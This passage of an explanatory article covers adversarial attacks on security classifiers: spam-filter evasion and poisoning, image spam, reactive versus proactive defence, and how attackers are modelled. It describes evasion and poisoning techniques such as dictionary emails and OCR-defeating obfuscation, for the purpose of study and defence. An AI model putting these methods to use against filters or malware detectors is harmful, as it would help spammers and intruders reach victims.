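# Proactive security evaluation of pattern classifiers and the dispute over who discovered adversarial examples

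## Pattern classifiers in security and why they are attacked

A pattern classifier is a program that assigns an input to a class, such as spam or legitimate email. It measures features of the input and applies a rule learned from examples. Security systems use classifiers to filter email, detect malicious software and network intrusions, and check fingerprints and faces. In each case, someone benefits from the classifier's mistakes and usually controls part of its input. Proactive security evaluation means simulating that person's attacks during design, before the classifier goes into service.

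In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) of the University of Cagliari proposed a general procedure for evaluating a classifier's security. The evaluator describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, derives her best attack from that description, and measures how well the classifier withstands it. Researchers then disputed who had discovered such attacks first. A growing number of papers dated the subject from 2014, when images with imperceptible changes were found to fool deep neural networks. Biggio and Roli (2017) replied in *Wild Patterns* that this newer work was rediscovering what researchers in their own field already knew.

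### How a spam filter reaches a decision

The designer of a spam filter first chooses the features, often a list of words, say 20,000. Each email then becomes a row of 20,000 ones and zeros, written x, with a 1 for each listed word it contains. This discards word order and everything else about the email that the list leaves out.

Next the designer collects training data, which consists of emails that somebody has already labelled as spam or legitimate. A learning algorithm turns them into a rule. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, a 2008 paper by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, describes how this works in SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time. SpamBayes scores each word by comparing how often it appears in spam and in legitimate email. If a word occurs in 20% of the training spam and 1% of the legitimate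 email, its raw score is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 0.95. The program moves the scores of rare words towards a default value, since a few occurrences are weak evidence, and combines the scores of the most telling words in a new email into a single number between 0 and 1. By default, SpamBayes labels an email legitimate if it scores up to 0.15, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" if it scores in between.

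Most classifiers have this shape. They compute a real-valued score, the discriminant function g(x), and compare it with a threshold. In the simplest case the function is linear:

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Each word has a weight w, which is positive if the word suggests spam and negative if it suggests legitimate email. The constant b is called the bias. The filter passes the email if g(x) is below zero and blocks it otherwise. Suppose "viagra" has weight +2, "free" +1, "meeting" −1.5 and "regards" −1.5, with a bias of −0.5. An email with "viagra" and "free" scores 2 + 1 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the filter blocks it.

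In a linear classifier a word shifts the score by the same amount whatever else the email contains. Nonlinear classifiers drop that restriction. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier whose learning algorithm looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two classes. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a conference paper of 2013 that they posted again four years later, write its discriminant function as

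g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

Here the xᵢ are training examples, yᵢ is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a legitimate one, and αᵢ is the importance that training gives the example. The kernel k measures how similar the new input x is to the training example xᵢ. If k multiplies the matching features of the two inputs and adds up the products, the SVM is linear again. A popular alternative is the RBF kernel, exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which equals 1 when the two inputs are identical and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. With this kernel, an email gets a high score if it lies near important examples of spam, and the boundary between the classes can bend around them.

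A small neural network instead gets its curved boundary from a layer of m hidden units between the features and the output. Unit k computes its own weighted sum of the features, hₖ = Σⱼ vₖⱼxⱼ + bₖ, and maps it to a value between 0 and 1 with the function δₖ = 1 / (1 + e^(−hₖ)). The output unit takes a weighted sum of the δₖ and maps it in the same way, so g(x) also lies between 0 and 1 and the threshold might be 0.5 instead of zero.

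The difference matters to an attacker. Someone who knows the weights of a linear filter can read off the most useful words to add or remove. Against an SVM with an RBF kernel, or a neural network, the effect of a change depends on the rest of the input, and she has to search for a good one. (Researchers usually write "she", after the Eve and Carol of cryptography textbooks.)

### Two kinds of error

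Researchers in this field call the malicious class positive, so a false positive is a legitimate email that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a spam email that it lets through. The two errors are rarely equally harmful. A spam email that gets through wastes a few seconds, while a blocked job offer may go unread in the spam folder.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. A filter with a low threshold might catch 95% of spam but block 8% of legitimate email, and raising the threshold might reduce those figures to 80% and 1%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of spam caught against the share of legitimate email blocked, for every possible threshold. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, and a perfect filter's curve goes straight up the left-hand side. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve as one number, which is 1 for a perfect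 filter and 0.5 for random guessing. Because false positives (blocked legitimate emails) are more harmful in spam filtering, Biggio and colleagues measured only the area where the filter blocks at most 10% of legitimate email. This measure, AUC10%, has a maximum of 0.1.

These figures mean little if the designer computes them on the training emails. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) gives the extreme case of a lookup table, which returns the right label for every training example but cannot label a new one. Designers therefore keep some labelled emails out of training and use them as test data.

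### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack changes an input at test time so that a trained classifier misclassifies it. Adding "meeting" and "regards" to the email above lowers its score from 2.5 to −0.5, so the filter lets it through. Researchers published attacks of this kind on spam filters in 2004 and 2005. Spammers misspelled incriminating words, padded their messages with innocent ones and, from 2005, put the text inside pictures. They can only change a message so much, because people must still be able to read the advertisement.

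A poisoning attack inserts or changes training data so that the classifier trained on it makes errors. The attacker needs a way to influence that data, and *Adversarial Pattern Recognition*, a tutorial outline from the International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR), points to two ordinary ways. Some systems retrain on whatever data they receive in operation. Others, such as PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files, update themselves with feedback from users.

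The Berkeley experiment with SpamBayes shows how little access an attacker may need. Nelson and colleagues assumed only that the attacker could send emails to the victim, who would correctly label them as spam. Each attack email contained a whole English dictionary of 98,568 words, so training on it raised the spam score of nearly every word in ordinary correspondence. Adding 101 such emails to a training set of 10,000 made the filter misclassify so much legitimate email that most users would have gained nothing from keeping it on. The researchers pointed out that the attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests, because at 2% of the messages, the dictionary emails contained about seven times as many words as the entire original collection. A defender who checked message size would have had a good chance of noticing the attack.

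Poisoning can also help later spam get past a filter. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, imagine a spammer who takes the words of a planned sales pitch for watches, rearranges them into a harmless sentence and sends that first. A filter that uses only individual words cannot tell the two messages apart, so after training on the harmless one it may let the pitch through.

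The same group had sorted attacks along three axes in 2006, and Barreno and colleagues refined the scheme in 2010. *Influence* distinguishes causative attacks, which alter the training data, from exploratory ones, which exploit the trained classifier without altering that data. *Security violation* distinguishes integrity attacks, which get hostile inputs past the classifier as false negatives, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors, usually false positives, that legitimate users lose the service. *Specificity* runs from targeted attacks on one input to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class. The dictionary attack is a causative, indiscriminate attack on availability. A contractor who poisons a filter so that it blocks a competitor's bid is mounting the targeted version. Causative and exploratory attacks roughly correspond to poisoning and evasion, and Biggio and Roli treat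 the first pair of terms as older names for the second. But the exploratory class is wider than evasion. It also includes probing a classifier to learn how it works, and forging a victim's address on a spam run so that bounced messages and angry replies flood her inbox.

### The stationarity assumption

Designers usually forecast a classifier's performance with K-fold cross-validation. They split the collected emails into K parts, train the classifier on all but one, and test it on the part left out. They repeat this until each part has been the test set once, then average the results to get the forecast.

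It is a good forecast only if future emails resemble the collected ones. This is the stationarity assumption: inputs met in use follow the same distribution as the data collected during design. If X stands for the features, Y for the class and D for the collected data, the assumption is that

p_training(X, Y) = p_test(X, Y) = p_D(X, Y)

Cross-validation has the assumption built in, because it draws every training set and every test set from D.

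Many things break stationarity without malice. People write about new topics, companies redesign their newsletters, and a filter trained last year slowly goes out of date. An attacker causes a different problem because her changes depend on the classifier. Barreno and colleagues describe this as a game in which the defender chooses a learning algorithm and the attacker chooses a procedure for producing test data. Training then yields a classifier f, and the attacker's procedure takes as input whatever she has learned about f. The distribution of the test data therefore depends on the classifier being tested.

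Resampling D cannot reproduce that. D may well contain attacks, but they were aimed at older filters, before anyone had seen the new one. Collecting a hundred times as many emails would make the estimate more precise, but it would still measure the filter's performance on emails sent before attackers could adapt to it.

Classifiers that do equally well in ordinary tests can differ greatly in how well they withstand attack. Biggio and colleagues trained eight spam filters on 10,000 real emails, combining two learning algorithms with four vocabulary sizes, and tested them on the next 10,000. All eight did about equally well, so a designer going by accuracy could have picked any of them. The researchers then simulated an attacker who inserted or disguised words in each spam email. The filters' performance fell at very different rates, reaching zero once the attacker could change between 30 and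 50 words, depending on the filter. The attacker knew every weight in the filter, which few spammers do, so the results reflect a bad case rather than a typical one.

Retraining is a natural response to slow, innocent change in the data, and designers may also retrain regularly to keep up with evasion. But Barreno and colleagues warned in their 2006 paper that retraining makes causative (poisoning) attacks easier, because an attacker gets repeated chances to steer a classifier that keeps learning, perhaps too gradually for anyone to notice.

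### The researchers and where they met

Much of the early work came from three groups that knew each other well. Battista Biggio, Giorgio Fumera and Fabio Roli worked in the department of electrical and electronic engineering at Cagliari. The Berkeley group included Marco Barreno, Blaine Nelson, Anthony Joseph, Doug Tygar and Benjamin Rubinstein. Pavel Laskov led the third group, at the University of Tübingen in Germany, where Nedim Šrndić also worked. Nelson linked all three groups. He moved from Berkeley to Tübingen and then to Potsdam, and he co-wrote the 2013 paper on evasion with Laskov, Šrndić and researchers from Cagliari.

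An early meeting on the subject was the 2007 workshop *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security* at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Its organisers wanted to find out whether different security applications had problems and solutions in common, and whether machine learning could work at all against people trying to defeat it. Laskov and Richard Lippmann of MIT Lincoln Laboratory later edited a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* on the same subject, which included the Berkeley group's 2010 classification of attacks.

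From 2008 the field had a yearly workshop, AISec, held alongside a large computer-security conference. The first was in Alexandria, Virginia, according to dblp's bibliography page *Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence (AISec)*, which also lists Rubinstein, Nelson and Biggio among the editors of later proceedings. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, grew out of an invited talk at the 2010 workshop, and its title is still the name of the field.

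In September 2012 members of all three groups spent a week together at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer-science centre in Germany. Joseph, Laskov, Roli and Tygar organised the workshop and Nelson coordinated it. The participants listed in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (2012) include Biggio, Fumera, Šrndić, Rubinstein and Daniel Lowd, who had worked on the 2005 attacks on spam filters. The following year the organisers published a manifesto, *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security (Dagstuhl Perspectives Workshop 12371)* (Joseph, Laskov and colleagues, 2013). They called the study of learning in adversarial environments an emerging discipline and admitted that few methods came with provable guarantees. They also named areas beyond traditional computer security where the same problems might arise, including computer vision, though they were thinking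 mainly of biometrics.

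## Reactive and proactive security as two versions of an arms race

Designers of spam filters already responded to attacks by updating their filters. The Cagliari group proposed that they should also simulate the arms race in advance by acting as the attacker themselves. In *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack*, Roli, Biggio and Fumera (2013) drew the reactive and proactive versions side by side as four-step cycles, and Biggio and colleagues presented the same two cycles in 2014.

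| Step | Reactive cycle | Proactive cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker analyses the system | The designer models the attacker |
| 2 | The attacker devises an attack | The designer simulates the attack |
| 3 | The designer analyses the attack | The designer evaluates the attack's impact |
| 4 | The designer develops a countermeasure, for example by retraining or adding features | The designer develops a countermeasure if the impact is large enough to matter |

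### The reactive cycle

In Roli and colleagues' example, a spammer learns which words a filter treats as signs of spam and writes "che4p" instead of "cheap". The designer collects the messages that got through, works out what changed and retrains the filter on them. The filter's dictionary now includes "che4p", which probably has a high spam score because hardly anyone but spammers writes it. The spammer then studies the updated filter and starts again.

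A reactive designer spends no effort on hypothetical attacks. But in every round the attack reaches users before the countermeasure exists, and the harm depends on how quickly the designer notices and responds.

Retraining is enough for "che4p" because the filter already uses words as features. For some other attacks, the designer has to add new features. If the advertisement is inside a picture, retraining a filter that only counts words will not teach it to recognise the advertisement. The Cagliari researchers used this trick, known as image spam, as their main example of a reactive arms race.

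### Image spam, move by move

Image spam is older than 2005, the date Biggio and Roli give. John Graham-Cumming, a consultant who kept a public list of spammers' tricks, made it the first entry in January 2003. Spammers at first linked to pictures on websites, then attached them to the message when email programs began to block remote pictures. *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) cites figures from the email-security company IronPort, in which images made up 1% of spam in June 2005 and 16% a year later. *The medium or the message* (Cosoi, 2006) gives a share of 30–40% by the end of 2006, based on figures from the antivirus company BitDefender.

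Designers had two early defenses against image spam. One was to store a signature, or hash, of each known spam image, which is a short code computed from the file, and block any image whose hash matched. The other was to use optical character recognition (OCR) to extract the text from a picture so that the filter could examine it as usual. Programmers announced OCR plug-ins for SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, in early 2006.

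Spammers attacked both hashing and OCR. They scattered random pixels over each copy of an image, which changed its hash. To defeat OCR, they drew random lines through the text, speckled the background, or cut the picture into rectangles that the email program put back together on screen. Some tried fonts that OCR could not read, but people could barely read them either, and the fonts soon disappeared. Biggio and Roli point out that the noise looked much like a CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites use to keep out spammers' programs.

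In August 2006 spammers began sending animated images in which frames of pure noise flashed past in milliseconds while the advertisement stayed on screen for minutes. A filter could beat this by examining the frame displayed longest. Spammers next divided the advertisement into strips on transparent frames, and then scattered its pixels over two frames, neither of which was readable alone. The developers of SpamAssassin's OCR plug-in told Graham-Cumming that their latest version merged such frames and read the result. He thought filters were coping, partly because the obfuscation was itself a sign of spam.

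Other designers gave up on reading the text and used visual features. Cosoi compared the colours of a new image with those of known spam images, allowing for small differences in shade and quantity so that random pixels mattered less. He reported a detection rate of 98.7% on a few million spam images. Spammers had made those images before they could adapt to the method, so the figure depends on the stationarity assumption. The method also missed any completely new image until somebody added it to the database, and new ones were appearing at about one a day.

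Image spam then declined. Symantec's *The State of Spam* (2007) put it at nearly 52% of all spam in January 2007, 37% in March, 27% in April and 14.5% in June, while total spam stayed level. Spammers had begun to store their pictures on legitimate hosting sites and send links, and in June they moved to PDF attachments. One kind of PDF looked like a professional stock newsletter and contained no noise. PDF spam peaked at nearly 20% of the total and had fallen below 1% by the end of August, according to Symantec figures in eWeek's *Spam and the Housing Bust*.

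Roli and colleagues admit that the cause of the decline is debatable. They suggest that the new filters deterred spammers, or that images took too long to generate and too much bandwidth to send. IBM's *X-Force 2008 Trend & Risk Report* contains some evidence for the second explanation. In November 2008 the closure of McColo, a Californian web host from which spammers controlled computers around the world, cut the spam reaching IBM's traps to about a quarter of its previous volume. Within days spammers switched from images to plain text, possibly to save bandwidth. But the volume of spam was steady in early 2007, which gives no sign that bandwidth was short then.

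A third explanation for the decline in image spam is that the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, suspended trading in stocks promoted by spam. The security news site Threatpost recalled in 2009 that the great majority of image spam in 2007 had promoted penny stocks, which the senders hoped to sell once the price rose. It quotes a Symantec report that credits the suspensions with a 30% fall in financial spam in the first half of 2007. The suspensions can explain only part of the decline, since the share of image spam fell by much more and spammers were still promoting stocks in PDFs in June. The move to PDFs is the best evidence that filters mattered, because spammers whose images still got through would have had little reason to change. If filters did cause the move, they mostly drove spammers to other kinds of spam.

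Image spam returned briefly in 2008 and 2009, and again in December 2013. In the 2013 return, spammers sent exactly the same picture for six days on average, so a simple hash filter could have stopped it. IBM guessed that the spammers expected filters to be unprepared after such a long absence.

### The proactive cycle

In the proactive cycle, the designers make the attacker's moves as well as their own. They write down their assumptions about the attacker, generate the inputs the attacker would produce, run the classifier on them and measure the damage. If the damage is serious, they develop a countermeasure and test the revised classifier the same way before deploying it. The procedure that Roli and colleagues describe covers only the steps up to measuring the damage. It may suggest a countermeasure, but building one is a separate task that depends on the application.

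An early experiment from Cagliari shows why the third step matters. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007), in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, simulated image spam of increasing difficulty. SpamAssassin adds up the scores of many rules and labels an email spam if the total exceeds 5. Its OCR plug-in contributed 3 points if it found a listed keyword, such as "stock", in an attached picture. The researchers took 1,779 real spam emails with attached pictures and replaced each picture with a clear one full of such keywords. They then obscured it in ten stages with three techniques copied from spammers:

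- random colours in the text and background
- letters shifted up or down over coloured shapes
- lines in the background colour that cut through the letters.

Even at full strength, people could still read the text.

The plug-in detected every clean picture. Its detection rate fell quickly as the random colours grew stronger, reaching zero at full strength. The cutting lines had little effect until about 80% of full strength, then also reduced detection to zero. With shifted letters, the plug-in still detected about 66% of the pictures at full strength.

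When the OCR plug-in failed completely, the whole SpamAssassin filter, with its text classifier and internet blacklists switched on, still caught between 75% and 90% of the emails. On emails with the spammers' own pictures, it caught 80.8% without the plug-in and 86.8% with it. A designer who tested only the plug-in might have concluded instead that SpamAssassin urgently needed better OCR. The researchers concluded that OCR was mainly useful against spam that has to look clean, such as messages imitating a bank. For other spam, they recommended detecting the obfuscation itself.

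This experiment was only partly proactive, because the techniques came from spam already in circulation. The researchers also left the rest of each email as the spammer had written it. A spammer who rewrote the text and sent it from an address not on a blacklist would probably have done better against the whole filter.

### What the proactive cycle promises

Roli and colleagues expect simulation to delay each step of the reactive cycle, because an attacker needs more time, skill and resources to find weaknesses once the obvious ones are fixed. The system should then stay useful for longer, with less supervision and less severe vulnerabilities. They do not expect the race to end, and they accept that the approach cannot account for unknown or changing aspects of the attacker. Their reason for expecting a delay is plausible, but they do not measure the delay.

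The effort an attack takes also depends on what the attacker knows. Security by obscurity relies on keeping some details of the system secret, while a system that is secure by design should remain secure even if the attacker discovers them. Roli and colleagues allow some secrets if designers can justify them, but they usually assume that the attacker knows at least the features and the learning algorithm.

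The strictest test gives the attacker perfect knowledge of the classifier. Its result is a lower bound on the classifier's performance under the simulated attack, since an attacker who knows less should do no more damage. A test that limits the attacker's knowledge is more realistic, but designers can rely on its result only as long as the withheld details stay secret. Little about SpamAssassin was secret because its code is public, and a spammer could install a copy and test messages before sending them.

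### The case for reacting

In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Benjamin Rubinstein of the Berkeley group, and their colleagues (2009) also assumed that the attacker knows the defence, but they questioned whether the defender needs to anticipate her attacks. Their paper is about a company's chief information security officer who cannot afford to repair every weakness. The usual advice was to look for weaknesses that attackers might exploit in future. The researchers proved that under certain conditions a defender who only responds to past attacks does almost as well as one who planned the best fixed defence with complete knowledge of the system.

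They model the system as a graph. Each node is a state, such as "the attacker controls the database server", and each edge is a step that takes her from one state to another. An attack a is a path from a fixed starting node. Each node on the path gives her a reward, and the rewards add up to her payoff. The defender has a budget B to divide among the edges. If edge e receives d(e), the attack costs her

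cost(a, d) = Σ d(e) / w(e), summed over the edges in a

where w(e) is the edge's attack surface, a measure of how hard it is to defend. The researchers compare this to blocking a corridor with bricks, where a wider corridor needs more bricks for a wall of the same height. Payoff divided by cost is the attacker's return on attack. The defender tries to keep it low enough that she goes elsewhere.

Suppose a company has a security budget of 12 and four servers, each one step from the internet with an attack surface of 1. One server holds credit-card numbers worth 6 to an attacker, and the others hold nothing she wants. A planner who knows this puts the whole budget on that server, so the attacker spends 12 to gain 6, a return of 0.5. A planner who can't tell the servers apart puts 3 on each, so the attacker spends only 3 to gain 6, a return of 2. With more servers, the uninformed planner does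 even worse.

The reactive defender starts with no information. In each round the defender divides the budget among the edges, the attacker sees the result and chooses a path, and the defender then learns which edges the attacker used and how large their attack surfaces are. Edges that nobody has attacked get nothing. The first attack on the credit-card server therefore meets no defence, but the defender then learns of the edge and puts the whole budget there. From the second attack on, the reactive defence is as good as the informed planner's, although the defender never learns what the server is worth.

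When attackers have used several edges, the defender divides the budget by a rule from online learning, the branch of machine learning that studies decisions made one round at a time. The share of edge e is

P(e) = β^S(e) / Σ β^S(e′), where S(e) = −(number of attacks that used e) / w(e)

and the sum runs over all the edges seen so far. Since β lies between 0 and 1, each attack on an edge increases its share. If β is 0.8 and attackers have used one edge three times and another once, both with an attack surface of 1, the shares are 61% and 39%. Another attack on the first edge raises its share to 66%. With a β close to 0, almost the whole budget would go to the edge that attackers had used more often, even if it led by a single attack. The formula that the researchers use for β brings it closer to 1 as attacks accumulate, which keeps the defender from overreacting to the latest one.

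Their first theorem is about the attacker's profit, meaning payoff minus cost. Over T attacks, her average profit against the reactive defender exceeds what the same attacks would have earned against any fixed defence by at most

B √(log|E| / 2T) + B (log|E| + m) / T

Here |E| is the number of edges and m is the average of 1/w(e). For the company with four servers, this is about 1.3 per attack after 100 attacks and 0.1 after 10,000. The theorem holds for every sequence of attacks, so the attacker gains nothing more by acting irrationally or trying to mislead the defender.

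The second theorem bounds the competitive ratio, which is the attacker's overall return against the reactive defender divided by her return against the best fixed defence. For any α above zero, the ratio is at most 1 + α, provided that

T ≥ ( (13/√2) (1 + 1/α) W )² log|E|

where W is the total attack surface of the edges that leave the starting node. In the example, the theorem guarantees a ratio of at most 2 after about 7,500 attacks, and of at most 1.1 after about 227,000. Learning can be much faster than that. If the attacker only ever goes for the credit-card server, the ratio is already about 1.01 after 100 attacks.

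Barth and colleagues also showed that no reactive strategy can guarantee faster learning, apart from constant factors. They imagine an attacker who tosses a coin to choose between two edges, so past attacks don't help predict the next one. With hindsight, though, one edge will usually have come up somewhat more often, and a fixed defence of that edge would have done slightly better. The "best fixed defence" in the theorems is chosen with this hindsight but cannot change, although the researchers report similar results when the planner may revise it a fixed number of times.

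Reacting works better than planning when the planner is wrong about the attacker's motives. Suppose the defender has a budget of 9 and two targets, worth 1 and 10 to the attacker, each with an attack surface of 1. A planner who thinks she wants the largest profit spends all 9 on the larger target, which leaves her a profit of 1 from either. If she really wants the highest return on cost, this plan fails badly, because attacking the smaller target costs her nothing. The reactive defender uses the same rule whichever goal she has. Reacting can also help when an attacker overlooks some weaknesses. If a company finds five equally serious faults in its software and criminals exploit only one, a reactive defender can concentrate on that one.

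### Whether the theorems apply to classifiers

According to Barth and colleagues, the result depends on two conditions. No single attack can be catastrophic, and the defender must be able to move the budget without penalty. Spam filtering meets the first condition, since one more advertisement does little harm. A system that controls entry to a building may not, and the researchers concede that reacting is a poor defence against a catastrophic attack because there is no next round. Retraining fits the second condition better than designing new features does. Adding "che4p" to a filter takes little work, whereas reading or comparing pictures required new software.

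The defender also has to observe each attack, and Barth and colleagues suggest using an intrusion detection system to do this. That does not help much if the classifier under attack is the intrusion detection system, since an evasion attack succeeds when the classifier labels it legitimate. Recipients of spam can see it and complain, but a malicious file that gets past a detector may go unnoticed for a long time.

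Another assumption is that every unit of budget raises the cost of an attack by a fixed amount. The researchers defend this as a manager's view, in which many small repairs add up to a steady increase. The assumption is harder to defend for an individual classifier, because after a filter has learned "che4p", a spammer can write "ch3ap" with almost no extra effort.

New attacks are the most serious difficulty. In the model, an attacker incurs no cost the first time an edge is used. The theorems allow for this because each edge is new to the defender only once, so the average effect of new edges becomes small over many rounds. But the number of attacks needed for the second theorem grows with the square of W, the total attack surface of all the edges, and an attacker who keeps finding new edges can avoid the cost entirely.

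Whether spammers are in that position depends on what counts as a round. If each email is a round, there are millions of them and most repeat an old trick, so the theorems are reassuring. But designers cannot update a filter between emails. Symantec found that spammers aimed one kind of PDF spam at over 30 million users in eleven days. If a round lasts until the next update, and designers make each update in response to a new trick, the image-spam episode had perhaps a dozen rounds, which is too few for the bound on the attacker's return to apply.

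The model also leaves out legitimate users. In the model, spending more on an edge hurts only the attacker, whereas a stricter filter may also block legitimate email. Attackers can exploit this. Cosoi reported that spammers had begun to put company logos in their pictures, and warned that a filter could learn to treat the logos as spam. A designer who retrained on these pictures without checking them would help carry out a poisoning attack.

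Even with these limits, the theorems weaken a common argument for the proactive approach, that a reactive defender is always one step behind. Being one step behind does little harm if each new attack does little damage and attackers then repeat it many times. Defending against attacks that never happen also wastes money. The proactive cycle lets designers measure how much damage an attack would do, but they still have to judge how likely the attack is.

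### Using both approaches

Roli and colleagues at Cagliari describe simulating attacks as a complement to the reactive cycle, and Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) argue in *Pattern recognition systems under attack* that designers need both. They give examples of attackers getting past a complex system through trivial faults in parts that involve no learning, such as errors in the code that prepares the input. A designer who simulated only attacks on the learning algorithm would miss these faults, but could find them by examining real attacks.

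In their paper on security evaluation, Biggio and colleagues say that defenders must anticipate the attacker, but Barth and colleagues describe conditions in which a defender can do nearly as well without doing so. The better approach therefore depends largely on how much harm the first successful attack would do. Designers of a spam filter can wait to respond to most new tricks until spammers use them. When a single intrusion could do irreparable harm, designers have to look for vulnerabilities before an attacker finds them.

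## Modelling the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability

A designer who wants to simulate an attack first has to define the attacker. In their 2014 framework paper, Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker is rational and pursues her goal as well as her knowledge of the classifier and her control over the data allow. Once the designer has specified the goal, knowledge and control, finding the best attack becomes an optimisation problem. Earlier researchers had mostly made such assumptions for one application at a time, so a designer working on another application had to start again.

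### What the attacker wants

The designer first specifies which security violation the attacker intends. The framework covers the integrity and availability violations of the Berkeley classification, as well as privacy violations, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the system, such as a user's stored fingerprint. The designer then specifies the attack's specificity, also from the Berkeley classification, which ranges from targeted to indiscriminate.

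Error specificity was added to the model later. A spam filter can make only one mistake about a spam email, passing it as legitimate. The vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, sorted household objects into 28 classes, so it could mistake a cup for any of 27 other things. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, therefore separated error-generic attacks, in which any wrong class will do, from error-specific ones, in which the attacker wants a particular wrong class. A known terrorist avoiding video surveillance can be misidentified as anyone, but an impostor must be identified as a particular user. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, made the same distinction for poisoning.

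The goal must then become an objective function, a number the attacker tries to maximise. For an indiscriminate attack on a spam filter, this could be the share of spam that gets through. For a single email, it could be whether the filter passes it, but Biggio and colleagues rejected that option in the 2013 evasion paper because a designer can stop an email that barely crosses the threshold by moving the threshold slightly. Their attacker instead makes g(x) as low as she can, so that the filter passes the email with the greatest possible confidence.

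With more than two classes, Biggio and Roli score an altered input x′ by

Ω(x′) = max f_l(x′) − f_k(x′), with the maximum taken over all classes l other than k

where f_l is the classifier's confidence score for class l. In an error-generic attack, k is the true class and the attacker maximises Ω. Suppose the classifier gives a picture of a cup 0.6 for "cup", 0.3 for "detergent" and 0.1 for "hair sprayer". Then Ω is −0.3, and the attack succeeds once it rises above zero. In an error-specific attack, k is the class that the attacker wants, and she maximises −Ω. If she wants "hair sprayer", she starts from 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, so she has further to go.

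### Two meanings of "targeted"

Deep-learning researchers use "targeted" for what the Cagliari group calls error-specific. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) lists four goals for an attacker: reducing the classifier's confidence, getting an input assigned to any wrong class, producing some input that the classifier assigns to a chosen class ("targeted misclassification"), and moving a given input into a chosen class ("source/target misclassification"). The target here is a class, whereas in the Berkeley classification it is a set of inputs or the person they belong to.

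The two distinctions are independent, as a face-recognition system illustrates:

| | Error-generic | Error-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, in the Berkeley sense | The system takes Alice for anyone else | The system takes Alice for Bob |
| Indiscriminate | The system takes everyone for someone else | The system takes everyone for Bob |

In the deep-learning sense, both attacks in the right-hand column are targeted. Melis et al., Muñoz-González et al., and Biggio and Roli each added a footnote declining to follow Papernot's usage because it clashed with the older one. The footnotes had little effect. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines a targeted example as one the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen class, and so does *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023), a survey of attacks on image classifiers.

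The same attack on a malware detector can have opposite names under the two conventions. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes evading a malware detector as a case with a specific source class, malicious, and a specific target class, benign, which makes it a targeted attack in the newer sense. The Cagliari group would call the attack indiscriminate if the attacker would be content to get any of her files past the detector.

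### What the attacker knows

The 2014 framework divides the attacker's possible knowledge into five components:

- the training data
- the feature set, such as the list of words in a spam filter
- the learning algorithm and the kind of decision function, such as a linear SVM
- the trained parameters, such as the weight of each word
- feedback, such as the labels that the classifier gives to inputs she submits.

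In *Wild Patterns*, which appeared in its journal version in 2018, Biggio and Roli write the first four as θ = (D, X, f, w). Here D is the training data, X the feature set, f the learning algorithm and w the trained parameters. A hat over a symbol means that the attacker has only an estimate of that component. The notation gives four standard settings:

| Setting | θ | What the attacker must estimate |
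|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (white box) | (D, X, f, w) | Nothing |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data (grey box) | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) | Training data and parameters |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner (grey box) | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) | The learning algorithm as well |
| "Zero knowledge" (black box) | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | Everything |

An attacker who does not know the trained parameters can train a surrogate classifier on data she collects herself, ideally from the same kind of source as the designer's. For example, she might capture network traffic or gather emails from elsewhere. She then prepares her attack against the surrogate, hoping that it will transfer to the real classifier. If she can get the real one to label her data, she does better to train on those labels than on the true ones, because she wants the surrogate to copy the real classifier's mistakes too.

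The attacker uses the designer's learning algorithm in the surrogate-data case and a different one in the surrogate-learner case, usually because she does not know which algorithm the designer chose. Biggio and Roli also count it as the surrogate-learner case when she knows the algorithm but cannot work with it. For example, a decision tree's output changes in jumps, so she cannot tell from small changes to an input which way to go, whereas she can with a surrogate whose output changes smoothly.

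### What the attacker can change

To model capability, the designer first specifies whether the attacker can alter training data, test data or both. The designer then specifies whether the attacker can change the proportions of the classes, how many samples of each class she controls, and which features she can alter and by how much. Class proportions are separate from the rest because a spammer who sends twice as many messages raises the share of spam in the filter's mail without changing the content of any message.

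Most details of the attacker model depend on the application. Someone hiding an attack in a PDF file can add content but cannot feasibly remove any, and one addition may change several features at once. Malicious code must still work after the attacker disguises it. A poisoner usually cannot choose the labels of her training samples, so she must craft samples that the defender will label as she wants. For images, Melis and colleagues let the designer restrict changes to part of the picture, which could correspond to a sticker on a real object. A limit on total change, written d_max, represents the attacker's effort or the need to keep a message readable. The designer simulates stronger attackers by raising this limit step by step.

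An attacker may know about a feature but be unable to change it. The rival FAIL model, published in a *Technical Report* (2018) on evasion and poisoning, makes this distinction explicit. It describes the attacker's knowledge of the features, algorithm and training instances, and adds "leverage", the subset of features she can modify.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Muñoz-González and colleagues combined the three parts in one formula, which Biggio and Roli also use:

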